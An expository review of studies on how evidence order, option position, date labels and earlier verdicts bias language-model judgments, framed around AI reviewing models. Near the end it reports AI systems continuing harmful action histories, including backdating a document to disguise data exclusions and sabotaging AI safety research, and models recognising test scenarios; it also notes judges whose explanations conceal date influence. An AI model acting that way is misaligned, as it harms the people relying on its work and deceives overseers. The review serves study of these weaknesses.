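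*How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) reports that when models were given one assertion from a user and one from a document, in both orders, they relied more on whichever came immediately before the question. This makes the result in the criminal cases more credible, because the studies used different models and tasks. But the finding has the same ambiguity, since the assertion nearest the question was again the last one.

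Date information can add to the effect of position. In *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026), models had to settle conflicts between a written source and a numerical one. When the correct answer was to follow the more recent source, models generally did better if that source also came later in the context. Gemma models were accurate in both orders, while some Qwen3 models were more sensitive to the order. In an ordinary server log the newest entry is at the bottom, so a model with a recency effect may follow a correction because it comes last rather than because it is newer. The problem would show only when an old entry came last, as can happen when a search tool sorts results by relevance.

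Order also matters when the evidence is only numbers. Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, gave models points from an unknown curve one at a time and asked them to predict the rest of it. A model's final predictions could differ depending on the order in which it received the same points, while a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method for fitting curves, ended in the same state every time. The models' confidence also fell before it recovered. It fell sooner when the most informative points came first than when low-information points did, so starting with low-information points left the models confident for longer with little reason to be. Because a list of coordinates contains no story or argument, storytelling and rhetoric can't be the whole explanation for order effects in models.

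### Moving one finding through a longer list

A test with only two blocks of evidence cannot show what happens in the middle of a long context. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) tested models on lists of ten items. The models estimated the probability that a biological hypothesis was true, for example that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in a certain type of cancer cell. The researchers put one finding that strongly supported the hypothesis in first, fourth, seventh or tenth place. The other nine items were neutral and always in the same order. A model that ignored order would give the same probability in all four versions.

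The score is the model's belief when the finding comes first minus its average belief when the finding comes in each of the three later places. A positive score means the finding counts for more when it comes first. Scores are in decibans, a unit equal to ten times the base-10 logarithm of a ratio of odds, so an increase of one deciban multiplies the odds by about 1.26. For scale, the last column shows the probability a model would give with the finding first if it would give 50% with the finding later.

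| Model | Score (decibans) | 95% interval | In place of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibis0, classifier | +1.01 | +0.82 to +1.22 | 55.8% |
| Qwen3, answering directly | +0.69 | +0.21 to +1.18 | 54.0% |
| Qwen3, reasoning first | +0.20 | +0.11 to +0.30 | 51.2% |
| Ibis0, answering directly | +0.18 | +0.10 to +0.26 | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | −0.03 | −0.29 to +0.23 | 49.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 | −0.37 to −0.18 | 48.4% |
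| Ibis0, reasoning first | −0.27 | −0.34 to −0.21 | 48.4% |

Qwen3 here is an open model with 30 billion parameters, and the Ibis0 models are versions of it that the researchers trained to give accurate probabilities. Four of the seven entries gave more weight to early evidence, while Claude Opus 5 and the reasoning version of Ibis0 gave more weight to later evidence. GPT-5.6-sol showed no clear effect, although its interval is wide enough to include one as large as Claude's.

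A negative score doesn't quite establish a recency effect, because it compares the first position with the average of the other three. The finding could count most in fourth or seventh place rather than last. Averages can also hide a curve in the effect of position. In the version of Ibis0 that answers directly, the finding counted as much in last place as in first, so a test of only those two positions would have shown no effect.

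All these effects are small, and most would matter only in a close call. The criminal cases gave larger effects. If the guilt scale is treated as a probability, with 1 as 0% and 10 as 100%, the shift in GPT-4o's average with one rating is about 2.6 decibans and GPT-5.2's is about 0.5. The conversion is crude, but contrast would predict a difference in this direction. In the belief-adjustment model, order effects grow with the strength of the opposing items, and Igoe and colleagues surrounded their finding with neutral findings. A warning next to an equally strong reassurance is more like the criminal cases, so the biology results may understate the order effects a safety reviewer would encounter.

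Igoe and colleagues tested whether models combine opposing evidence correctly. They paired a supporting finding with a made-up finding of equal strength against the hypothesis, then checked whether the pair shifted the model's belief by the sum of the shifts each finding produced alone. They averaged over both orders, which removes any order effect. Qwen3 answering directly missed the sum by 7.5 decibans, which makes the odds wrong by a factor of more than five. Claude Opus 5 missed it by 1.6 decibans and GPT-5.6-sol by 0.3. A model can therefore pass an order test and still combine a warning and a reassurance badly, and a company that only swaps the order of the two notes would not notice.

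The classifier version of Ibis0 made the most accurate forecasts of any model in the comparison, but it also had the largest position effect. The comparison measured accuracy by the average squared gap between a model's probabilities and the outcomes.

### Whether newer models are better

Bessis and colleagues found that the order effect was smaller in GPT-5.2 than in the older GPT-4o, by about four-fifths with one rating and two-thirds with two. Cekinmez and colleagues concluded the opposite, that positional biases are worse in newer models than in their predecessors. Both could be right about the models they tested, because two models from one company are too few to show a general trend, and a trend across many models can have exceptions.

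The biology experiment doesn't settle the question. Its two frontier models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, had small position effects, and the untrained Qwen3 had a larger one when it answered directly. But the frontier models also came from other developers and wrote out long reasoning before they answered. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3's score was about as far from zero as Claude's, but with the opposite sign.

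Reasoning may partly explain the disagreement. Igoe and colleagues compared two pairs of models that differed only in whether they reasoned in writing before answering, and in both pairs reasoning moved weight away from the first position by about half a deciban. Qwen3's primacy effect shrank from +0.69 to +0.20, while Ibis0's went from +0.18 to −0.27, a slightly larger recency effect. Developers have trained many recent models to reason this way. If the shift is general, it would reduce bias in families that used to favour early evidence and increase it in families that were already neutral or favoured late evidence. A survey could then find newer models better or worse depending on which families it included.

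But that can't be why GPT-5.2 did better in the criminal cases. GPT-4o already favoured late evidence, so a further shift in that direction would have made GPT-5.2 worse. The models in that study also had to answer with only a number. Something else about GPT-5.2 must have reduced the effect, but the experiment doesn't show what.

The form of the test can also affect how models compare. Cekinmez and colleagues report that the timing of the question can change the direction of the bias, so the ranking of an old and a new model could depend on when the question comes. GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-4o in both rating conditions, but one alternative prompt that Bessis and colleagues tried roughly doubled its order effect. A study with a different standard prompt could have found a much smaller improvement.

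Researchers may also be counting different things. GPT-5.2's ratings depended more on the case and less on chance than GPT-4o's did. Small biases are easier to detect in a steadier model, so a study that counts statistically significant effects could find more of them in newer models even if the average shift had shrunk. Comparing the sizes of the shifts avoids this problem.

Model size also seems to be a poor guide to how much the order of evidence affects a model. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* found no consistent relation between a model's parameter count and how it handles conflicting sources. Norman and colleagues did find that, in pairwise comparisons, stronger judges changed their verdicts less often when the answers were reordered. But a model may handle the order of options well and still give too much weight to the last piece of evidence.

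There is strong evidence that GPT-5.2 is less sensitive to order than GPT-4o on these six cases, but only weak evidence of a general improvement. Testing several generations of models from each of several developers on the same opposing evidence, with reasoning on and off and the question in different places, would give a clearer answer. Until then, a company that replaces its reviewing model should repeat its order tests on the new one and check the direction of the effect, because a correction for the old model's recency effect could worsen a primacy effect in the new one.

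## How the order and date labels of options change a choice

A model can also favour an answer because of its place in the list. Suppose the company asks its reviewing model which of two plans for freeing disk space is safer, deleting the payroll folder or compressing it. A model with an option-order bias might pick the first plan even though it gives the most weight to the last note about the folder. A tester can tell the two effects apart by swapping only the plans in one test and only the notes in another.

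A simple review whose instructions end with "answer APPROVE or BLOCK" still contains a list of options, and the model may favour whichever word comes first. A tester who reorders only the evidence will miss this bias.

### How position adds to an option's score

Before a model writes each word, it computes a score for every candidate and converts the scores into probabilities. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, treat option-order bias as a constant added to the first option's score. With two options, the probability of choosing the first is then

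> P(first) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d + α)/T))

Here d is the first option's score advantage from content alone, α is the bonus for coming first (negative if the model favours the second position), and T is the temperature. The next table shows the effect of α = 1 at T = 1.

| Better option's lead | Chosen when listed first | Chosen when listed second | Effect of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a tie) | 73% | 27% | 46 points |
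| 2 | 95% | 73% | 22 points |
| 4 | 99% | 95% | 4 points |

The position bonus is the same in every row, but it matters most when the model has little reason to prefer either option. At temperature zero, position decides the choice exactly when one option's lead over the other is smaller than the bonus.

Buchanan and Foster gave 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, pairs of investments with a stated return and risk. When the two investments were identical, most of the models chose almost entirely by position. Llama 3.1 8B, the least affected by position, split its choices roughly 58 to 42. After the researchers combined the results from both orders to cancel out the effect of position, every model ranked an investment with a higher return and lower risk above a worse one. The better investment may still have lost in one of the orders.

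A bias towards "option A" could be a bias towards the letter rather than the position. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) tested models on lists of up to 160 candidates. Most models' choices were concentrated near the front, even when the researchers reversed the index numbers, so position seems to matter more than number. *One Bias After Another* (2026) also found position bias in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training and could pass the bias on.

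### Breaking ties or overriding a preference

In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin and colleagues tested whether order only breaks ties or also overrides real preferences in GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, all now superseded. The options were paint colours and résumés from four professions, both grouped into four levels of quality. The researchers chose closely matched options within each level, so the results show how order can affect close calls but not how often it decides ordinary choices.

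At temperature zero, every model chose the same position in at least 98% of the colour comparisons at each quality level. A model would do this if it had no colour preference, or if its preference was weaker than the position bonus. The researchers therefore repeated the comparisons at temperature 1, where random variation can reveal a weak preference.

The paper's worked example gives one colour a value of 5 and another 5.1, with a bonus of 0.2 for being listed first. At temperature zero, the colour listed first always wins, by 5.2 to 5.1 if it is the weaker colour and by 5.3 to 5 if it is the stronger. With random noise between −0.4 and +0.4 added to the value of the colour listed first, the weaker colour wins 62.5% of the time when it is first, and the stronger colour wins 87.5% of the time when it is first. Averaged across both orders, the stronger colour wins 62.5% of the time.

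Yin and colleagues call a preference robust if the model picks the same option in both orders at temperature 0 and also picks it more often at temperature 1. A preference is fragile if position determines the choice at temperature 0 but the model picks one option more often at temperature 1. If the model picks neither option more often at temperature 1, it is indifferent. Eight of the 12 combinations of model and colour level showed a fragile preference (p < 0.05), when chance alone would produce fewer than one. In one résumé comparison, the model chose one candidate 1.5 times as often as the other at temperature 1.

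This is good evidence that order did more than break ties. It is weaker evidence of harm, because the test measures which option the model prefers, not which is better, and because even a trivial preference would count as fragile with enough repetitions.

As quality fell, the models switched from favouring the first option to favouring a later one, but at different points. For résumés, Llama 3 8B switched below the second quality level and GPT-4o-mini below the first. A constant bonus for an option's position can't explain such a switch. Yin and colleagues suggest that a model compares each option with an implicit standard, so that good options gain from coming first and poor ones lose. That doesn't explain why GPT-4o-mini, when given three colours, always chose the middle one at one quality level.

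Order also outweighed gender. GPT-4o-mini chose women in 54.8% of mixed-gender comparisons, but it chose the candidate in its favoured position in 92.8% of them.

People show primacy and recency when choosing from lists, but Yin and colleagues know of no evidence that people switch between the two as the quality of the options changes, or that they prefer the middle option. They compared their models with published research and did not test people. The same test would be hard to run on people, who remember their earlier answers and have no temperature setting. A pattern that is unusual is not necessarily a larger bias. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), people and models chose from 48 songs in random order, and position influenced people more than it influenced most of the models.

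### Choosing who survives

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, studied scenarios in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model must decide which group survives by answering "Case 1" or "Case 2". Takemoto had earlier used such scenarios to argue that most models share some human priorities, such as saving people over pets and larger groups over smaller ones.

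Oh and Demberg found that the earlier scenarios were unbalanced. Case 1 was the option that saved the larger group about three times out of four, and the option that saved pets instead of people about as often. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore have seemed to favour larger groups and pets. With balanced scenarios, two versions of the open model OLMo chose Case 2 96% and 99% of the time. GPT-4 chose Case 2 59% of the time and Case 1 33%, while Llama 3.1 70B chose the two nearly equally often.

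The researchers then changed how they presented the options, but not the facts. The table shows how often two of the models chose a different group to save.

| Change | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios trade places, labels stay | 19% | 78% |
| Labels trade places, scenarios stay | 37% | 10% |
| New separator between instructions and scenarios | 11% | 12% |

These models ran at temperature 0.6, so some of the changes are random. The last row gives a rough upper limit on the random changes, because a new separator should hardly affect the choice. Mistral's figures fit a preference for a position better than the preference for a particular label that Oh and Demberg infer. A model that followed the label would change its choice in both of the first two tests, but one that followed the position would change it only when the scenarios moved.

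Only 12.6% of Llama 3.1 70B's choices stayed the same across 16 combinations of wording, order and labels, and the smaller models were much less consistent. Llama 3.1 70B was most consistent about saving more lives and saving people over pets.

The models were highly accurate across the different wordings when one case killed pedestrians and the other spared them. They could evidently follow the instructions, so the instability came mostly from the dilemmas. The scoring equation predicts this, because position is unlikely to change the choice when one option has a large lead. However, the easy scenarios also had fewer considerations to weigh, so uncertainty may not be the only difference between them and the dilemmas.

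These driving scenarios involve high stakes but are unrealistic, since a real car would not depend on a one-word answer from a chatbot. In a more realistic safety decision, a reviewing model must either shut down a hospital's booking system or leave a suspected intruder connected. Both options are bad and the model may have no clear preference, so the order in which the software lists them could determine its choice.

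### Option order in current models

The order of options could strongly bias older models. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), a reanalysis of earlier data, found that they chose the first text between 11% and 92% of the time, depending on the model and the material.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, tested newer models on general-knowledge questions with four possible answers. They put the correct answer in each position in turn and measured the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions.

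| Model | Answering directly | Asked to think step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 points | 5.1 points |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.8 points | 2.9 points |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 points | 1.5 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 points | 3.6 points |

Larger models generally did better, but DeepSeek-V4, with 1.6 trillion parameters, was no steadier than Qwen3 32B when it answered directly. Models in a mode that writes out long reasoning before answering were almost unaffected. Language also made a large difference. In Chinese, GPT-5.2's gap was 20.8 points even when the prompt asked it to think step by step. A company that tests its reviewer only in English could miss this gap.

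The prompt's content can also introduce a bias. Adding five worked examples raised DeepSeek-V3.2's gap from 1.6 to 10.1 points when it answered directly, perhaps because the correct answers in the examples were spread unevenly across the positions.

These gaps probably understate the effect in close calls, because a model's choice is harder to change when it strongly favors the right answer. *PerSo* (2026) used a less clear-cut task, a choice between two attempts at persuasion. Twelve of the 15 models chose the first between 45% and 58% of the time, while Gemma-27B and two versions of DeepSeek-V3 chose the second in 60% to 65.5% of cases. Extreme leanings toward one position seem much rarer than they were, but a model that chooses each position about equally often can still change many individual choices when the order is swapped.

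### Preferring whatever has the newer date

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested whether two models prefer texts labeled as newer. Each model chose the better of two answers to a factual question, or the better of two short stories, with one text labeled as written in 1950 and the other as written in 2025. The researchers then swapped the dates and left the texts in place. Each model judged 100 pairs of each kind.

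| Judge and material | First text chosen when "new" | First text chosen when "old" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, factual answers | 72% | 42% | 30 points |
| GPT-4o, stories | 77% | 61% | 16 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, factual answers | 58% | 42% | 16 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, stories | 77% | 73% | 4 points |

The paper describes the difference as the share of verdicts that flipped, but it is a net figure, so flips in opposite directions cancel out. At least 30 of GPT-4o's 100 factual verdicts must have changed, and more could have if some flipped the other way. The experiment can't separate a preference for 2025 from a distrust of 1950, because both date labels changed at the same time. Some distrust of a scientific explanation from 1950 would be reasonable, but distrusting a story because of its date is harder to defend.

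Both judges' explanations cited qualities such as clarity and completeness and never mentioned the dates. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, found two exceptions among six judges. On factual questions, 46% of Gemma 3 27B's explanations and 57% of Qwen3 235B's mentioned the dates, but their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 points. On stories, their explanations almost never mentioned the dates, and the shifts were nearly as large. Claude 3 Haiku's choices on stories shifted by 71 points, and none of its explanations for them mentioned the dates.

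A company that audited these judges by reading their explanations would have missed most of the influence. But models do sometimes give newness as a reason. In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026), recency made up 14.3% of the references to status or authority in models' explanations of their picks. Newness may seem a more acceptable reason for recommending research than for preferring a story.

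In addition to the pairwise test described earlier, Fang and colleagues at Waseda University in Tokyo had seven models rank 100 passages from search results for each query. They then dated the lowest-ranked passage 2025 and each passage above it one year earlier, so the top passage was dated 1926. When the models ranked the list again, the average date of the top ten was 0.8 to 4.8 years later, depending on the model and the set of queries, and one passage moved 95 places.

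Completely reversing the list would have made the top ten 90 years newer, so relevance still mattered far more than date. The shift of up to 4.8 years may also overstate the preference for newness, because the oldest dates started at the top and even random reshuffling would have made the top ten newer. A second ranking without dates would have shown how much reshuffling to expect.

The pairwise test has a milder form of the same problem. The preferred passage always received the old date, so any random reversal counted as a preference for the newer passage. Even Qwen2.5 72B, the model with the fewest reversals, reversed 8.9% of its preferences. *The Silent Judge* gives cleaner evidence because it swapped the labels both ways, although the models it used as judges are also out of date.

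### When the newer source should win

A model should give a correction more weight than the text it corrects, but a later date alone is not a reason to prefer a source. For example, if a revised safety notice extends the time that administrators must keep payroll backups from 30 days to 90, and a newsletter a week later still gives the 30-day rule, the model should follow the notice. A recent timestamp can also mislead, since a trivial edit may update it without changing the page's advice.

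*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) studied real cases in which official guidance in medicine, law, software and platform policy had changed. The danger in these cases was that a model would give too little weight to how recent its information was. GPT-5.5 answered 83 medical questions correctly without help, but after receiving one outdated document it got 74 of them wrong.

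The researchers tested whether models can use dates properly by keeping an old document fixed and changing only the date on which the model had to answer. The guidance was still valid on one date and had lapsed by the other. The dates alone changed the models' answers only modestly. When the text also stated when the guidance stopped applying, Qwen2.5 72B switched correctly in all 50 cases and Llama 3.1 70B in 47. A revised safety notice should therefore state which notice it replaces and from what day, because a model may not work that out from two dates.

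Models can also make the opposite error and favour older information because of what they learned in training. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) found that four open models sometimes preferred an outdated fact even though they could produce the newer one when the prompt specified the time. A model that favours options with recent date labels in a comparison may still give outdated advice when the prompt doesn't mention a date.

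## How earlier verdicts and outcomes affect the next decision

A company can save money by sending its reviewing model many requests in one conversation instead of starting a new conversation for each. By the time the model reaches the request about the payroll folder, its context may hold thirty earlier verdicts and reports of what happened after the approvals. Unless the earlier requests were related to the folder, their verdicts and outcomes shouldn't affect the decision.

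Earlier verdicts and outcomes could affect a model's next decision in several ways. A model with a recency effect would give the latest verdict or outcome more weight than older ones. A model that imitates its own record would continue the pattern it finds there, even if the pattern lies far back. Or the model may be following instructions to treat the record as a guide. A tester can tell these apart by changing one thing at a time. Moving a bad approval from the end of the record to the beginning should weaken a recency effect. Presenting the record as another reviewer's work should weaken self-imitation, and removing the instructions should end any effect that depends on them.

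### After a run of yes or no

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether a run of earlier verdicts changes the next one. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions about whether code was ready for use, a forum comment was appropriate or a meal was healthy. Each question came either alone or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 questions and answers of the same kind. The earlier answers were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. They were all correct, and Temkit wrote them into the conversation as if the model had given them. Each model answered each question ten times in each condition.

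Each condition's score is the share of target answers after the history minus the share when the item was shown alone. The target is "no" after a mostly-"no" or balanced history and "yes" after a mostly-"yes" one. The average score was −0.054, meaning target answers were about five percentage points less common after a history. The pattern is clearer when the three results are shown separately as changes in the share of "yes" answers.

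| Earlier answers | Change in "yes" answers |
|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | +11 points |
| Evenly split | +10 points |
| Mostly "yes" | +5 points |

All three histories made the models more likely to answer "yes" (approve), by about 9 points on average. The headline figure is smaller because a rise in "yes" counts as negative in the first two rows and positive in the third. Temkit describes the overall shift as a move towards "no", but the paper's own examples also show a shift towards "yes". GPT-4.1 Nano rejected a comment beginning "This is the dumbest idea I've ever heard" in all ten runs when it was shown alone, and approved it in all ten when it followed ten mostly negative verdicts.

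The models were 6 percentage points more likely to say "yes" after a mostly-"no" history than after a mostly-"yes" one, the opposite of what they would do if they imitated their earlier verdicts. This looks like a contrast effect, in which mediocre code may seem acceptable after a run of terrible code. The effect is smaller than the general rise in approvals, which appeared even after a balanced history.

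Some of that rise may have been an improvement. When GPT-4.1 Nano judged code with no earlier verdicts in the conversation, it gave "yes" an average probability of only 13%, although Temkit had labeled a third of the test items clearly good. The correct verdicts in the history may have shown the model what standard to apply, and the probability of "yes" barely changed for clearly bad items. Temkit recommends starting a new conversation for each item or, if that isn't possible, mixing good and bad items in each batch. But a new conversation could make a model like Nano too strict again.

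In 15.3% of comparisons, the models' most common answer to an item differed from their most common answer when they saw the item alone. The rate was 29% for code, 11% for comments and 6% for meals. Some of these answers would probably have changed on a simple rerun too, though taking the majority of ten answers removes much of the noise.

Models' answers shifted most on items they were uncertain about. The average score was −0.041 for items on which a model's ten answers had all agreed when the item was presented alone, and −0.135 for items on which they had been most divided. Relative to the spread of scores within each group, the effect was roughly twice as large for the uncertain items. Larger models' answers shifted less, with average scores of about −0.04 for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, compared with −0.12 for GPT-4.1 Nano.

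### Whether the latest verdicts count most

On average, fifty earlier verdicts shifted the models about as much as five did, so the effect must build up within the first five turns, although Temkit tested nothing shorter. Llama 3.2 3B was an exception in a follow-up on code. When its history grew from 5 to 50 turns, its probability of "yes" rose by a further 4 points if the earlier verdicts were mostly "no" and by a further 13 points if they were mostly "yes".

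Temkit also tested directly whether the position of earlier verdicts matters. GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B judged code after 50 earlier verdicts, of which 45 were balanced and five were skewed towards "no". The share of "no" answers fell by 36 points when the skewed verdicts came first, 39 when they came last and 38 when they were spread out. These differences are well within what chance would produce, and Temkit concludes that position is irrelevant.

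The result shows no recency effect, but it's only weak evidence against one. On the same items, 50 balanced verdicts with no skewed group lowered the share of "no" answers by 30 points for Nano and 45 for Llama, an average of about 38. The skewed verdicts therefore seem to have added nothing wherever they were placed, so this test couldn't show whether position changes their effect. A better test would use a group of verdicts that does change the answer, and put it at the beginning in one condition and at the end in another.

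Whether the earlier turns contained any judgments mattered more. When Temkit replaced those turns with 50 trivia questions and answers, the shift shrank to 5 points for Nano, which could be chance, and 18 points for Llama. A long conversation alone therefore explains only part of the effect in these two models. Nobody has run the same control on the larger models.

In another experiment, three small models judged all 21 items of a kind in a single conversation, so the record of earlier verdicts was their own. When the good items came first and the bad ones last, "no" answers rose from 7% near the start to 100% by the fourteenth item. Temkit suggests that the record was reinforcing itself, but also notes that the later items deserved a "no". A model with no memory of its earlier answers could have produced the same rise. When good and bad items alternated, there was no clear drift.

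### How firm the AMEL figures are

About 7% of the responses contained no clear "yes" or "no", and Temkit left them out. They came mainly from Qwen3 30B (28% of its responses) and Claude Opus 4.6 (22%), which often answered that it depended. Temkit calculated that if all these responses had counted against the effect, the average shift would fall from 0.17 standard deviations to 0.025, which is close to zero. If they had all counted in its favour, it would rise to 0.32.

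Neither extreme is likely, because the missing answers would all have to lean the same way. Leaving Opus out hardly changed the result. But models probably hedge most on borderline items, where history had the largest effect, so the missing answers could change the result more than the same number of randomly chosen answers would.

The test items are a further weakness. Temkit wrote them, and five outside annotators often disagreed about which pieces of code were clearly good, borderline or clearly bad, and code showed the largest effect. Measuring uncertainty from each model's own answers avoids these labels, but the results still depend on which items were chosen.

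Temkit did not test people, but Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) studied real decisions by asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires in *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy*. All three groups tended to make the opposite decision to their previous one, for reasons unrelated to the merits of the case. According to PBS's *How gambler's fallacy affects your decision making*, an asylum judge who had approved the last applicant was 3.3 percentage points more likely to reject the next. The tendency was stronger after a longer run of identical decisions.

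The researchers think that people expect a run of similar cases to end sooner than it would by chance, so a judge who has just approved several applicants looks harder for a reason to reject the next one. The 6-point contrast in Temkit's data goes in the same direction but may have a different cause. Temkit's mostly-"no" histories consisted mostly of bad items, so the contrast could come from differences in item quality rather than from an expectation that the verdict would change. Showing the models the same items with different verdicts attached would distinguish between these explanations.

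### Reacting to the last outcome

A model can learn from a record that includes results, but the latest result alone can mislead it. Suppose nine approvals in ten save the company a little time and the tenth destroys something valuable. A reviewer that judged approvals only by the latest result would see a success nine times in ten.

Two of the gambles in Horowitz and Plonsky's experiment offer a choice between a safe option that always pays nothing and a risky one. In the first, the risky option gains 1 point nine times in ten and loses 10 points otherwise, for an average loss of a tenth of a point per round. People still chose it 71% of the time, and the two models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, chose it 74% to 90% of the time, depending on the model and how it received the history. In the second, the gains and losses are reversed, so the risky option usually loses 1 point but occasionally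 gains 10, and it comes out ahead on average. People chose it in only 28% of rounds and the models in 14% to 49%.

In total, both groups therefore behaved as though the rare event hardly mattered, but the sequence of choices shows that the models do not learn as people do. After a rare loss, the models mostly avoided the risky option in the next round, but this reaction had almost disappeared a round later. A rare gain had the opposite effect, which faded just as fast.

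People's choices were least sensitive to the rare event three rounds after it happened, then gradually became more sensitive to it. Earlier research puts the peak at about 12 to 15 rounds after the event. Psychologists call this the wavy recency effect. One explanation is that people search the sequence for a pattern and come to feel that another loss is due.

Surprising outcomes also made people switch options, even when the outcome favoured the option they had just chosen. People who had chosen the safe option and then saw the risky one lose 10 points switched to the risky option 58% of the time, compared with 48% when they saw it gain 1. The models instead moved towards whichever option had just done better.

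This pattern persisted even when every prompt included a full list of past results, from which the models could have calculated the average payoffs. GPT-4o mini sometimes followed a slightly different rule that also ignores everything before the last round. In an ordinary conversation, 88% of its choices matched those of a player who keeps an option while it pays and switches when it doesn't, compared with 78% for a player who picks whichever option paid more last time.

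A reviewer that learned in this way would be cautious for one request after an accident and then go back to approving. But newer models may make better use of a list of results.

In *Large Language Newsvendor*, Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025) found the same habit in a business task. In each of 15 rounds, models decided how much stock to order before knowing customer demand. Demand was random within a range stated in the prompt, so the last round's demand did not help predict the next. When demand was equally likely to fall anywhere in the range, GPT-4 moved its order towards the last demand after 86% to 93% of its largest misses, and GPT-4o after 83% to 100%. People in an earlier study did so after only 17% to 38% of their largest misses, and usually left the order unchanged.

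A model that picked its order at random each round would also move towards the last demand more than half the time, because an unusually low order is likely both to fall short and to be followed by a higher one. The models moved towards it too often for this to fully explain their behaviour. But in one condition, GPT-4o moved away from the last demand after 83% of its smallest misses.

### Copying a record of actions

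There is better evidence of imitation in agents, whose history is a record of actions rather than verdicts. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested three small or older models on eight tasks that included mazes, online shopping and games. Qwen3 8B scored 54.4 on average with its full history and 64.9 with only the last six rounds. GPT-4o mini gained much less, going from 64.6 to 66.0.

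Recency can't explain the gain, because removing the older steps would have changed nothing if only the latest one influenced Qwen3. A shorter context could help for other reasons, such as having less text to search. Wan and colleagues argue for imitation because, as a model wrote each word of a reply, it drew heavily on the words at about the same place in its earlier replies, as it would if it were copying from a template. This pattern doesn't prove that copying caused the mistakes, but when the researchers trained Qwen3 to prefer the actions it chose with a shorter history, the pattern weakened and Qwen3's scores rose.

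In *History Anchors*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) tested whether a model would continue a harmful course of action. Each of 100 scenarios, set in areas such as healthcare, finance and research, described three harmful steps already taken and offered four next steps. Two were safe, such as reporting the problem or pausing for a review, and the other two continued the harm or made it worse. Seventeen models chose under neutral instructions, and then again with one added sentence asking them to act consistently with the record.

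| Model | Unsafe, neutral instructions | Unsafe, told to be consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 91% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 4% | 7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 100% |

The top four models in the table never took a fourth harmful step after seeing three in a row under neutral instructions, which is strong evidence against automatic imitation in these scenarios. When the three earlier steps were all safe, the added sentence telling models to follow the record led to unsafe choices in at most 8% of scenarios for any model. Frequent unsafe choices required both a harmful record and the instruction to follow it, so the effect is mainly instruction following, with the record supplying the content of the instruction.

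Some models went further than consistency required. In one scenario, a student has been discarding inconvenient survey responses, and an adviser asks for the raw data. With the added sentence, 13 of the 17 models chose an unsafe step, and nine of those chose to backdate a document to make the exclusions look planned.

The smaller models may have resisted because they were safer or because they were worse at following the instruction. Rodríguez Salgado favours the second explanation, suggesting that the same skill helps a large model continue both useful and harmful patterns. A direct order to choose the harmful step would be a useful comparison. If the large models refused the order but obeyed the request for consistency, that would mean they hadn't recognised what they were being asked to do because of the record, whereas if they obeyed both, the record would matter less.

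Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro differed in that they often chose the unsafe step without being told to be consistent. They may have been imitating the record, but the study didn't test them under neutral instructions with a safe record or with no record, so they might have chosen the unsafe step anyway. Option order also played a part, since Gemini's rate of unsafe choices under neutral instructions fell from 76% to 47% when Rodríguez Salgado rearranged the four options.

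### One harmful step or three

A further test varied how many of the three earlier steps were harmful, always with the request for consistency.

| Harmful steps | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100% | 44% | 3% or less |
| Two | not given | 98% | 76% |

The harmful steps seem always to have come after the safe ones, so a record with one harmful step was two safe actions followed by a harmful one. A model that relied only on the last action would treat that record much like one in which every action was harmful. Gemini's jump from 4% with no harmful steps to 100% with one is consistent with this, but GPT-5.5's choices are not, since a single harmful step at the end hardly changed them. Putting the harmful step first would show whether Gemini was responding to the latest action or would respond to a harmful one anywhere in the record.

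The exact percentages are uncertain because each model answered each scenario only once per condition. Opus 4.7 chose the unsafe step in 91% of scenarios in the main test but only about 70% when this test repeated the same condition. All the models answered with their written reasoning switched off or reduced where the provider allowed it, and they only named an action. Rodríguez Salgado wrote the histories by hand, and they are shorter and tidier than a real agent's log.

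Kirk, Souly and colleagues used more realistic records in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* and found much lower rates. They tested four Claude models as research agents inside a fictional AI company. Another model wrote task histories in which an agent had begun to sabotage safety research, and the Claude models took over at various points in those histories. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. None of the four sabotaged anything in a separate test without such a history.

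Three of the four models occasionally acted harmfully after a record of harmful steps, even when they weren't asked to be consistent. The models rarely recognised that the earlier steps were not their own, so a forged record is probably a fair substitute for a real one. But when asked, they could tell the test scenarios from ordinary use, and they may have behaved better because of it.

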